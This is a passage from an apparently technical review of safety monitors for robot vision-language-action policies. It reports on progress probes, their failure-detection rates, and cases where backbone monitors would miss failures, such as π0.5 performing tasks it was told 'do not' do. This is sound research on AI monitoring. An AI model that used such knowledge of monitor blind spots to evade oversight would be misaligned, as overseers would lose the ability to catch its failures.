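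Other monitors read mainly the backbone. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remains. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the correct answer at time $t$ is $1 - t/T$. The monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the amount that should remain if the run takes the average time $\mu$:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

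If successful runs last 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe gave a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one about 91% of the time. On tasks it had not been trained on, it did so 90% of the time. The probe needs no examples of failure and runs in a small fraction of a millisecond, but it works less well as an alarm. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 19% of failures by halfway through an episode and 64% by the end.

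The same kind of probe worked fairly well on PaliGemma before any robot training. It explained 69% of the variation in progress on successful runs, compared with 83% in π0.5. Its score for separating failures from successes was 0.88, compared with 0.93 in π0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the information this monitor uses was already available in a general vision-language model, which supports the hope that a less altered backbone stays readable. But training on robot actions made progress easier to read, so preserving the original backbone as closely as possible is not always best for monitoring.

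On a real arm, the probe scored 0.78 overall at telling failed moments from normal ones. It scored 0.26, worse than guessing, when the arm poured coffee beans into a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the internal states much. But probes trained without the coffee-bean task scored 0.84 on it, so the states apparently contained a usable signal. With only 20 test runs per task, either score could be far from the true value.

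### What a backbone monitor would miss

A monitor that reads only the π0.5 backbone cannot predict anything that depends on the expert's noise, such as which side of a bottle the arm takes when both are possible. Predicting that requires reading the expert or the finished action chunk.

Reading the action chunk alone is not enough either, because it contains the next movement but not whether that movement suits the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two monitors that use only the policy's predicted actions. In simulation, one separated failed from successful runs with a score of 0.79, and the other did no better than chance.

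Misunderstood instructions are harder to catch. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before a task instruction, π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials. With ordinary instructions, it succeeded in 26 of 30. The difference could be chance, but the prohibition clearly did not stop the robot. Yet a linear probe on the model's late layers distinguished the kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy.

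A monitor that checked whether the policy represented the prohibition would therefore detect that it did, and might report no problem. A progress probe would probably not flag a problem either, because the task would advance on schedule.

Despite this result, π0.5 does use language. On the Goal tasks, where one scene allows ten different tasks, an empty instruction lowered its success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. The policy may respond to the words for objects and actions but overlook "do not". LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, so π0.5 has probably had little chance to learn what a prohibition requires.

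It is also unclear which network causes the failure. The backbone's text tokens contain the word "not", but the knockout experiments suggest that the expert finds its target mainly through image tokens that already carry the goal. If the backbone marks the soup can as the target despite the prohibition, the error occurs before the expert runs, and a monitor that reads the image tokens could predict that the arm will pick up the can. If those tokens carry the prohibition correctly and the arm picks up the can anyway, the error occurs in the expert, and only a monitor that includes the expert could explain it.

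*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility. Steering policies' internal states towards patterns found in successful runs raised success rates by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. The paper concludes that current policies often have the relevant knowledge in the backbone but fail to retrieve it while generating actions. A backbone monitor would then find the right knowledge and miss the failure. But the same method helped a policy that generates action tokens one at a time, so the problem need not lie in a separate expert.

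For the forbidden tasks, researchers could train a probe to identify the target object from the backbone's image tokens under ordinary instructions, then apply it under "do not" instructions. If the probe still identified the forbidden object as the target, they could look for the error in the backbone, where more interpretability tools are available. If it did not, they would have to trace how the expert produced a reach for that object even though the backbone represented the prohibition correctly.
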